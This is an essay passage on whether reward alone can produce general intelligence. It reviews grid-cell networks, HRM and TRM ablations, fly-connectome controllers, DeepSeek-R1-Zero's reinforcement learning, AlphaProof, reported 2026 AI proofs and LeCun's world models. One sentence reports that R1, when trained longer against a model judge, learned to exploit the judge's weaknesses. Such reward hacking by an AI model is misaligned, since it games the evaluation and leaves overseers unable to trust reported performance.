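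Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (2022) disputed the claim that nobody had designed the grid pattern. They trained thousands of networks on path integration with different settings. Nearly all learned the task, but few developed grids. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) explains that grids needed both particular settings and place-cell targets shaped like a "difference of Gaussians", a bump with a shallow dip around it.

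Any pattern in space is a sum of waves of different lengths, and a network with limited capacity stores mainly the strongest ones, so the shape of the target matters. In a plain bump, the longest waves are always the strongest, so there is no preferred wavelength. Subtracting a second bump with the same volume but √2 times the width cancels the long waves. The strongest waves left have a length of about 5.3σ, where σ is the width of the first bump. The network stores waves of that length, and three of them crossing at 60 degrees add up to a triangular grid. The choice of this target and its width therefore largely determines the grid and its spacing.

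*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) had already described a similar sensitivity to training settings in a recurrent navigation network. Triangular grids appeared only with a low learning rate and a strict limit on the size of each update, and a higher learning rate produced square grids. The paper also reported grids in a network that navigated purely by sight and, having no memory, could not do path integration.

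Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues, who had worked out much of the theory of grid patterns in 2019, replied to Schaeffer and colleagues within weeks. They argued that the theory reliably predicts whether grids will appear, so most of Schaeffer's networks had failed to produce them for known reasons. On this view, a theory explains grids if it gives the conditions under which they appear, even if those conditions are specific. Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the theory was only "occasionally suggestive" and that path integration itself still did not produce grids.

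The reply is persuasive about when grids arise, but it doesn't show that the need to navigate is enough to produce them. Both sides accept that the choice of training target matters, but they disagree about whether that choice reflects something real about the brain or was a way to get the expected result. For an engineer, the more important finding is that most of Schaeffer's networks tracked their position well without grids. Grids may still have helped Banino's agent with the harder task of heading for a goal, but it was compared with only a few other designs, not with every way of tracking position.

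### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The most closely examined recent example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, cite three features of the brain: higher areas work with more abstract information, they change more slowly than lower areas, and feedback between areas refines the result. HRM therefore has a slow module meant for planning and a fast one meant for detail. The loop runs as follows:

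1. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's current state.
2. The slow module updates once, using what the fast module has found.
3. HRM does this twice and then reads an answer from the slow module.
4. An outer loop feeds both states back in, up to 16 times. In training, HRM compares its answer with the correct one each time round and adjusts its weights.

HRM has 27 million weights, far fewer than a large language model, and it started from random weights and trained on about 1,000 examples per task. It scored 40.3% on the public test of ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a language model of the time, scored 34.5%.

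Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse cortex. They estimated that the slow module's activity used about 90 independent dimensions and the fast module's about 30, a ratio of 3. An untrained copy of HRM showed no such difference between its modules. In the mouse cortex, the ratio between high and low areas is about 2.25. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational, and many otherwise unrelated networks could share a ratio.

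The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the ARC benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles and examined how much its parts contributed. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on the hidden puzzles, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score on the public puzzles by only about 5 points, even though the replacement wasn't tuned. The outer loop made far more difference. Running it twice instead of once added 13 points, and running it eight times doubled the score.

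Wang and colleagues had also given a biological justification for the useful part, training at every round of the outer loop, by pointing to brain rhythms that regulate when learning occurs. However, as ARC Prize points out, an earlier AI design called the Universal Transformer already had a similar loop. The brain has so many feedback loops that almost any loop in an AI system could be justified this way.

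Jolicoeur-Martineau went further and rebuilt the system without any biological argument. In her account, the slow state is just the current draft of the answer, and the fast state holds the working. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one network of two layers for both jobs. With 7 million weights it scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and it won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. Her ablations on hard Sudokus compare the alternatives:

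| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks for the two jobs | 82.4% |
| TRM with HRM's learning shortcut | 56.5% |
| TRM with one state instead of two | 71.9% |
| TRM with seven states | 77.6% |

The shortcut in the fourth row corrects the weights using only the last update of each module, instead of tracing the error back through a full cycle. Wang and colleagues had recommended it partly because the brain could plausibly do the same. Using it in TRM lowers the score almost to HRM's.

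Two states still beat one in these tests, and researchers have since disagreed about why. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a transformer with a single state, applied repeatedly, solved slightly more whole Sudokus than HRM, while networks that made only one pass did much worse. When they swapped states between puzzles, they found that the slow state carried the solution in Sudoku but the fast state carried the developing route in mazes, a pattern that a fixed division into planner and worker would not produce.

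Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merged TRM's two states into one and replaced the nested loops with a single update, but let different parts of the state change at different speeds. The fastest parts keep only the latest result, while the slowest lose about 2% of an old result at each update, so they take some 34 updates to lose half of it. The network's answer comes only from the slow half. Its accuracy on hard Sudokus was 3.8 percentage points higher than TRM's. With a plain single state, the network memorised its training puzzles, getting over 99% right, but solved at most 57% of new ones.

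So the separate modules were unnecessary, but the difference in speed seems to have been useful. Glass and colleagues think it helps by keeping the network from settling too quickly on an answer that fits only the training puzzles. This explanation doesn't involve planning, which was the slow module's role in the brain analogy.

Sapient Intelligence (2026) has since built a language model with a billion weights on the same plan and claims that it needed a thousandth of the training text that leading models use. A fair test would compare it with an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same text.

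### Networks wired like a fly's brain

A more literal way to borrow from biology is to copy a connectome, a map of every neuron and synapse. The important control is a network with the same number of neurons and connections, but with different neurons connected to each other. The usual method is to swap connections. If neuron A connects to B and C connects to D, the researcher connects A to D and C to B instead, and repeats this many times with other pairs. Every neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections.

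In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the wiring of a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons, inside a simulated body without any training. One fixed rule turned smells and approaching objects into sensory neuron activity, and another turned motor neuron activity into leg movement. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in arenas with walls, compared with 18% when its connections were rewired and 7% for a random walk at the same speed. The result shows how much behaviour wiring alone can produce, and it fits Zador's view that animals inherit most of what they do. However, an odour activated 68% of the cells in the simulated fly's learning centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly.

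A brain's wiring can also help a network that learns. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, trained a controller with the fly's wiring, first to imitate an expert program and then by RL. On the hardest turns, its angle error averaged 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.6 for a rewired version and 13.9 for an ordinary network with more weights. A network with random wiring lost control altogether.

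On other tasks the advantage shrinks or reverses. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained a model of the fly's visual system to tell which way an edge was moving. At first the real wiring had a clearly lower error than random wiring (0.51 against 0.70). But both networks had started from weights trained on the real wiring. When both started from the same random weights, the difference vanished. These networks trained for only five or ten steps, so the test is weak evidence of how they would compare after longer training.

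Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, explain why a fly's wiring might work well in a fly but be mediocre in a machine. The real wiring reached 64% accuracy at telling circles from stars, while networks with freely shuffled connections reached 70%. The real wiring outperformed only the controls that kept connections about as short as the fly's. Long connections use an animal's energy and are harder to grow, but these drawbacks barely affect a simulated network.

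Together, these results suggest that a fly's wiring is valuable mostly for walking, turning and finding food with a fly's body and senses. Copying it makes sense for building an artificial fly, but building general intelligence would require working out which features of the wiring are useful to any learner and which are there because a fly is small and has to save energy. A map of connections doesn't show which features are which.

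### What a successful ablation leaves open

A good ablation shows that a part helps a particular machine with a particular task, but not that anyone needed biology to find the part. Ablations clearly show that replay helps, but Lin used it without drawing on the theory of the hippocampus. They also show that distributional RL helps, although its inventors were thinking about probability. A failed ablation does not always rule out the biological idea, because the designers may have copied the wrong feature. HRM's designers, for example, built two modules where two speeds would have been enough.

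Hassabis and colleagues mainly argued that studying the brain narrows the vast search for ways to build intelligent machines. Testing that would require comparing how often ideas from the brain work with how often ideas from elsewhere do. The familiar list of borrowed parts can't be used for this comparison because people compiled it afterwards from the successes, and hardly anyone publishes a neuroscience-inspired layer that made no difference. A fairer test would record where each proposed part came from before anyone tried it, then count how many from each source prove useful in ablation tests.

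## Language models: learning from human text first, then from reward

AlphaZero and the hide-and-seek agents never learned a language because nothing in their worlds required one. Language models learned dozens of languages, along with law, chemistry and programming, mostly by predicting the next word of text that people had written, without any reward. The most general AI systems so far therefore got their breadth from a method that Silver and colleagues considered insufficient by itself, which makes them the hardest case for the reward-is-enough hypothesis to explain. Developers added reward later in training, and researchers disagree about how much it contributed.

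### What the 2021 paper expected

Silver and colleagues acknowledged that the major recent advances in language had come from predicting the next word in a large body of text, but they doubted that this would produce the rest of what people do with language. People talk while looking at and handling things, as when two cooks discuss the best way to peel a fruit, and they talk to get something done. A network that only predicts text does neither, so Silver and colleagues suggested that richer language might come from maximising reward.

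"Reward is enough" (2021) was partly right to doubt that predicting text would teach a network to use language for a purpose. A freshly pretrained network given a question may continue with more questions, because exam papers are full of them. Companies correct this by training the network on examples of good answers, and then with rewards based on people's ratings. But the network already knows the language by then, and pretraining has taught it far more than the paper suggested it would.

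Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, read its title more narrowly. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he told the psychologist Stephen Hanson that "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." On this reading, an agent may learn by any method that works, so the success of text prediction doesn't contradict the hypothesis. That success is harder to reconcile with the paper's conjecture about trial and error.

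Hanson objected that it is hard to say what the reward is when a child learns to talk. In his example, a child says "we go to the store", the mother corrects it to "we went", and the child keeps saying "we go". Similarly, in 1970 the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found in recordings of parents and children that parents' approval depended mostly on whether what the child said was true, and hardly at all on whether it was grammatical. Silver and colleagues could reply that being understood is rewarding enough, since it gets the child milk. But the child still needs to hear other people speak, because a reward for getting milk would not lead it to invent the English word "milk".

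Researchers have tried to get language from reward alone by letting agents invent their own. Typically, one agent sees a picture and sends a string of initially meaningless symbols to another, which uses them to pick the picture out of a set. Both earn a reward if the choice is right. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel had agents direct one another around a simple simulated world. The agents learned to combine symbols for an action, a place and an agent, but the designers had to penalise large vocabularies to get this result. The same year, Satwik Kottur and colleagues found that agents with fewer restrictions solved their task with codes that had no such structure. In 2019 Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues reported that agents gave the longest messages to the most common items, the reverse of what people do.

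These agents invented useful codes, but no experiment appears to have produced anything like a human language, in which people can discuss almost any subject. A defender of the reward route can fairly say that the agents' worlds were so simple that they didn't need such a language.

### What a child hears

Children learn to talk from far less language than models do. Recordings in American homes suggest that a young child hears roughly 12,000 words a day from adults, which would come to about 44 million words by the age of ten. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or very roughly 11 trillion words. That is about 250,000 times as many words as the child would hear in those ten years.

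Models use much of that text to acquire knowledge rather than grammar. Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train models on no more than 100 million words, which would take over twenty years to hear at the rate above. The best entries came close to much larger models on tests of grammar, but not of knowledge or reasoning.

The comparison also leaves out that a child sees and touches the things people talk about, and starts with a brain that evolution shaped. Some researchers think the difference lies mostly in what children see, and want machines to learn by predicting video. Others would look for it in the brain's built-in structure. The data gap shows that today's models learn inefficiently, but it isn't evidence that children make up the difference by learning from reward.

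### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The clearest public account of what reward can add to a pretrained model is by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They took the pretrained network, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and trained it with RL without first showing it any worked solutions. The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the details of the training loop:

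1. The model receives 32 questions with answers that a program can check, and writes 16 solutions to each. A fixed prompt asks it to reason first and then give its answer.
2. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with the correct one. For a coding problem, it runs the code on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does using the required layout. The content of the reasoning earns nothing.
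3. The program compares each solution's reward r with the rewards of the other solutions to the same question, using A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes the words in solutions with a positive A more likely and the words in solutions with a negative A less likely. Limits on each update keep the model from changing too abruptly.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and, ignoring the reward for layout, a correct one earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The group's average replaces the critic used in actor–critic methods, so there is no need to train a second large network to estimate values.

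If all 16 solutions are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Pretraining matters because it makes a correct solution more likely to appear among the 16. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time will succeed at least once in 16 tries about 93% of the time. If its chance were one in a million, only about one in 60,000 groups of 16 would contain a success.

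Training ran for 10,400 steps, during which the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the team took the most common of 16 answers to each question. Its solutions grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. It also suddenly began using the word "wait" more often as it went back over earlier steps. Nobody had written examples of this behavior for the RL stage, although the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code.

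The gain was large but narrow. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the model before and after RL on several tests:

| Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| IF-Eval, following instructions exactly | 58.6% | 46.6% |

The score on the broad exam barely changed, because the model had learned those subjects in pretraining. It got worse at following instructions. To build R1, the version for the public, the team added example conversations, rewards for preferred answers and further training on general text.

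The starting network also mattered. The team had first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, which failed to improve on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion weights or more improved a great deal. A 7-billion-weight model already specialised in mathematics also improved, scoring 22.3% after RL compared with 7.9% for its ordinary version, so suitable pretraining can partly make up for size.

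Copying a stronger model worked better still. A 32-billion-weight model reached 47.0% on AIME with RL, while the same kind of model reached 72.6% after learning to imitate solutions written by R1. A worked solution gives a learner much more information than a single reward score. But R1 first had to learn to find those solutions through RL.

### AlphaProof

DeepSeek's checker tested only the final answer, so a lucky guess or a bad argument could earn the full reward. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, avoids this by writing its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the agent observes what remains to be proved, and its action is to write the next line of the proof. Each line gives a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. If a proof splits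 into parts that need 3 and 10 more lines, its return is −10, set by the longer part. This encourages the agent to split problems evenly.

Silver and Sutton's description of AlphaProof begins with human proofs and moves on to the agent's own. The full training had an earlier stage:

1. A network with 3 billion weights learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
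3. Another language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. A poor translation was still useful, because it was still a statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.
4. AlphaProof attempted these millions of statements, searching through possible steps much as AlphaZero searches through moves. Lean checked the results, and the network learned from its successful proofs and disproofs.

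Supplementary tables by Hubert and colleagues show that steps from human proofs in Mathlib still made up 10% of the training data in the last stage.

AlphaZero could start every game from the same position and play against itself, but mathematics has no single starting position, so people had to supply AlphaProof's problems. AlphaProof produced the great majority of its proofs itself. RL clearly improved it, and its success rate on unseen contest problems rose throughout the last stage of training. The final agent solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with a short search of 300 simulations. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly longer searches.

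For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and continued its training on those before trying the original. On past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, it solved 43.7% with 12 hours of search on one of Google's AI chips, and 58.3% with an average of 500 chip-days of this extra training per problem.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after two to three days of extra training on each. A separate DeepMind program solved the geometry problem. The two programs scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, another language model generated hundreds of candidate answers.

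Hubert and colleagues call pretraining an "essential foundation" for the later stages. They did not report a version trained without it, so AlphaProof's results leave open whether reward alone would have been enough. But they show that an agent can get far more practice from reward than human proofs could provide.

### Does reward create ability or draw it out?

Guo and colleagues concluded that pretrained models already have great potential for reasoning, which RL can bring out. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this potential is present before RL by comparing pretrained models with the same models after RL. They gave each model k attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

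The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the pretrained models overtook them on every mathematics test when both had tens or hundreds. On a set of science and maths problems called Minerva, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a test has two questions, and the models have these chances of solving each one in a single attempt:

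| | Question A | Question B | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 56% |

RL has made the model far more useful to anyone who asks once, but the model has almost lost the ability to solve question B. Yue and colleagues found signs of this in real models, which solved problems more reliably after RL but solved a narrower range of them. They also found that the pretrained models could already produce the reasoning that the RL-trained models used.

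A model can reach a correct answer by luck in 128 tries, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the models could solve. On one set, the pretrained model answered 25 such questions and gave at least one sound argument for 24. The RL-trained model also answered 25 and gave at least one sound argument for 23, so luck doesn't explain the result.

The result is less damaging to RL than it first appears, because almost any model can produce a correct solution given enough tries. If a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its reliability on each step to 95%, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The pretrained model could already produce the proof, but only in the sense that a beginner at Go can play a champion's moves without having the champion's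 ability. Yue and colleagues sensibly limit their test to a practical number of attempts, but the boundary they measure then depends on that number.

A 2025 experiment supports the view that RL mostly draws out existing ability. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a maths model from Alibaba's Qwen family with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its score on a standard maths test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so the training must have strengthened habits the model already had, such as working through problems in computer code. Other model families mostly didn't benefit from random rewards.

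Mingqi Wu and colleagues then found that the Qwen model had probably seen the test. Given the first 60% of a question, it could complete the rest word for word more than half the time. On new arithmetic problems it could not have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady gains. The random-reward result is therefore a warning about one family of models and its test scores, but it doesn't show that reward in general teaches nothing.

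Longer training runs gave different results from Yue's. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instructions. They reported that it learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it got. Yiyou Sun and colleagues designed new families of programming problems that their starting model never solved in 128 attempts. The model learned nothing when it was rewarded only for complete solutions. When they first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later required it to pass every test, the model almost never succeeded for a long stretch, then improved abruptly to near-perfect scores. What it learned carried over to similar problems and to new combinations of the same skills, but poorly to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

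The partial credit gave the model feedback on its progress before it had solved a whole problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of problems lets reinforcement learning take a model beyond the abilities it gained in pretraining.

It is hard to tell from commercial models whether RL extends abilities beyond those learned in pretraining, because nobody outside the companies that make them knows what data they were pretrained on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training small models from scratch on artificial maths problems. RL helped these models solve new problems that were slightly beyond what pretraining had covered. It also helped with a type of problem that made up only about 1% of the pretraining data, but did little when that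 type was almost absent.

This evidence suggests that short RL runs mostly make a model use its existing abilities more reliably, while longer runs can add new abilities if there is a path of intermediate successes. AlphaProof supports the claim about longer runs, since its later versions solved problems that earlier ones couldn't solve even with far more search. In every case, the model needed some initial ability, which it got from text.

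### Sutton's case against language models

In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Richard Sutton*, an interview in which Sutton argued that language models are the wrong place to start. Sutton thinks that intelligence requires a goal, and that predicting the next word isn't one because it doesn't change anything in the world. In his view, a language model also has no ground truth, meaning nothing shows whether what it said was right. In RL the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can test what it was told beforehand. Language models also don't learn in use. If a model predicts what a user will say next and the user says something else, its weights don't change.

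Patel replied that a model which won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad did have a goal, solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a model can have a goal in mathematics, but said that mathematics differs from the physical world. Finding a proof is like planning, because the consequences of each step follow from the rules. In the physical world, an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions.

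Sutton's first two objections are strong against pretraining alone but much weaker against R1-Zero, which had a goal and a checker. His point about learning in use still applies to most language models. Patel gave the example of a new employee, who becomes useful by picking up how the company works and what its clients prefer. Sutton replied that the world is too big for anyone to teach all this in advance. Patel also argued that models adapt within a conversation, for example by abandoning a failing approach to a maths problem, but he agreed that some form of continual learning is necessary. AlphaProof is a partial exception, since it changes its weights while working on a hard problem. But it does this for days on one problem with perfect feedback, and standard networks tend to become less able to learn over long runs.

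Patel mainly argued that Sutton doesn't have to choose between human text and experience. Human text gives a model a reasonable starting point, from which it can get some answers right and then learn from experience. Sutton replied with the argument of "The Bitter Lesson", and suggested that researchers who start from human knowledge become too attached to it. AlphaZero's victory over its human-trained predecessors supports his view. StarCraft supports Patel's, since the agent that began without human games lost to a very easy bot. DeepSeek's loop also shows why a starting point matters, because a model has no success to learn from when all 16 of its solutions to a problem fail.

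They also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples of what to do, and that squirrels don't go to school. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to the trial and error and prediction that people share with other animals. He said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to human intelligence. Progress in AI so far counts against this as a guide to engineering, because machines can already prove theorems but still can't move through trees as well as a squirrel.

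Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, responded in October 2025 that animals are a misleading example of learning from scratch. Like Zador, he thinks that most of their abilities come from evolution, which AI companies can't rerun. He called pretraining a crude substitute for evolution and said it produces something more like a ghost of human writing than an animal. He also criticized the way companies now use RL. A model may write for several minutes and receive a single score at the end. If the answer is right, training reinforces every step that led to it, including the mistaken ones.

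In a 2023 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, disputed the claim that imitation can't surpass people. He argued that predicting text very well requires understanding what produced it, so someone could ask a good enough model what a person with unusual insight would do, even if no such person had ever existed. This is a reasonable guess about how a model could go beyond its data, though he had no experiment to support it.

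By November 2025 Sutskever had moved closer to Sutton on other points. He told Patel that models generalise much worse than people, and that a capable system should keep learning on the job as a bright teenager would. He compared today's models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but is less useful in a job than one who practised for 100 hours and did well. He partly blamed how companies use RL, since they choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on.

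### The proofs of autumn 2026

Silver regards systems that build on human knowledge as fundamentally limited, and a proof found with a language model has tested the strongest version of that view. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

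Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson (November 2026) discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs concern the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers, much like the better-known determinant. The determinant takes a manageable number of additions and multiplications even for large grids. The proofs show that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the late 1970s.

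No person knew these proofs, so a system trained on human text can go beyond human knowledge and, at least in some cases, beyond human methods. OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solutions to certain problems. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction. Hubert and colleagues had written only a year earlier that moving from contests to research mathematics would be particularly hard, because research requires building new theories.

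The proofs do not refute the weaker claim that imitation alone would not have been enough, because none of these systems relied on it alone. They also searched on a huge scale and used Lean to check whether a proof was complete. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). That is about a century of continuous work for one agent.

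The human contribution varied. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how an internal model found a faster method for a central logic problem with no human input. Levent Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Mathematicians also contributed through earlier work. When OpenAI proved that one form of quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined, a committee of outside experts accepted the proof but said it didn't properly credit the human research it built on.

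Neither company appears to have published how much text its model was trained on, how much RL followed and on which problems, or how well the pretrained network would have done with the same search. Without this information, outsiders can't tell how much pretraining and RL each contributed. Pretraining may have supplied nearly all the ideas from the literature, with search and Lean used to find the combination that worked. Or RL on millions of problems may have produced methods of proof that appear nowhere in the text. The Unique Games construction suggests that RL produced some new methods, but it could also have come from an unusual combination of old ideas.

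The proofs also don't refute Sutton's objection about the physical world, because he had already treated mathematics as a separate case. Reward is easiest to supply where a computer can check the result. DeepSeek's researchers found no equally reliable reward for writing, and when a model judged the output, longer training led R1 to exploit the judge's weaknesses. For such tasks, they relied on human examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

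## Approaches built on prediction or built-in structure

Few tasks have a checker as reliable as Lean, so some researchers conclude that a general learner can't get most of its knowledge from reward. Some of them would have machines watch the world and learn to predict it, and others would build in knowledge or rules before learning starts.

### Learning by watching

Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, has argued since 2016 that reward carries too little information. He compared intelligence to a cake, with learning by prediction as the bulk of it, learning from labelled examples as the icing and RL as the cherry. He estimated that a learner gets a few bits per trial from a reward, ten to ten thousand bits from a label and millions from a piece of video.

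Each game of Go gives one bit of reward, so AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games provided only about 0.6 megabytes. The program still became superhuman, so it must also have learned from its own searches, which got their information from the rules of the game. LeCun's arithmetic is therefore a good argument against learning from the reward number alone, but Silver and colleagues don't propose that.

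In 2024 LeCun also estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model of the time. He assumed 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry about 20 megabytes a second. Most of this data is redundant, since one moment looks much like the next. LeCun replies that prediction needs redundancy, because a learner can't predict one part of the data from another if the parts are unrelated. That is a fair reply about learning to see, but children blind from birth receive none of this data and still learn to talk and reason, so visual data is unlikely to be what a language model most lacks.

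LeCun's 2022 position paper proposes a design that combines a predictive world model with behaviour driven by intrinsic motivation, according to the abstract quoted in Benzon's *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The design has six parts. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module scores those states, and the actor revises its plan to lower the score. A short-term memory holds the states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other parts to the task.

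The cost module has a fixed part, which plays the role of pain and hunger, and a trainable critic that estimates future cost. In RL terms, the fixed part is a reward with the sign reversed and the critic is a value function. The design keeps reward but uses it for much less. The agent learns how the world behaves mainly by observing it, then chooses actions by planning, with little trial and error.

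LeCun's world model uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which turns each scene into a list of learned features and predicts those features rather than the pixels of an image. If a ball on a ridge could roll left or right, the single picture with the smallest average error shows a faint ball on both sides, which never happens. A network that predicts pixels also has to predict how every leaf of a tree moves in the wind, while JEPA can leave out the leaves and keep the path of the ball. However, the network can make its predictions perfect by giving every scene the same features, so training has to prevent this.

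The largest test of the idea with LeCun's involvement comes from Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained it in two stages and then used it to control robots:

1. A network with a billion weights watched more than a million hours of internet video with patches hidden, and learned to predict the features of the hidden patches. A slowly changing copy of the network supplied the correct features, which kept it from giving every scene the same ones.
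2. The researchers froze this network and trained a smaller one on less than 62 hours of robot video. It learned to predict how the features change when the robot arm moves.
3. To carry out a task, the system receives a picture of the goal. It imagines many sequences of movements, picks the one whose predicted features come closest to those of the picture, makes the first movement and plans again.

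Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed none of the training data. Without reward or practice on the task, the system picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. It took about 16 seconds to plan each movement, while a comparable model that generated video took about four minutes. These results are good evidence for predicting features.

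However, people did much of the work. They supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, such as the object in the robot's grip, and tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. The system also doesn't learn from its failures, so an arm that drops the box is just as likely to drop it again. And some goals, such as keeping someone healthy for years, can't be given to it as a picture.

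The training results also weaken the argument from quantity of data. Going from 2 million videos to 22 million raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by only 1 point. In a separate comparison, selecting the more relevant scenes from a large YouTube collection raised it by 1.4 points. However, the researchers chose scenes similar to those in standard video collections, some of which they also used as tests. If the choice of data matters this much, that supports Silver and colleagues' view that an agent should gather its own.

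Sutton's position is closer to LeCun's than the cake analogy suggests. He told Patel that an agent should learn its model of the world from everything it senses, and that reward is a small but crucial part of that model. But LeCun would have the agent learn a lot by watching before it acts, while Sutton thinks that watching without acting is the wrong place to begin. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded the company AMI Labs to develop world models of this kind.

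### Starting with objects, people and causes

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argue that people learn fast because they start with the right kind of knowledge. Infants of about two months expect objects to persist when hidden and not to pass through one another, and somewhat older infants expect people to have goals. Children build on this knowledge to form causal models, which explain why things happen as well as which things occur together.

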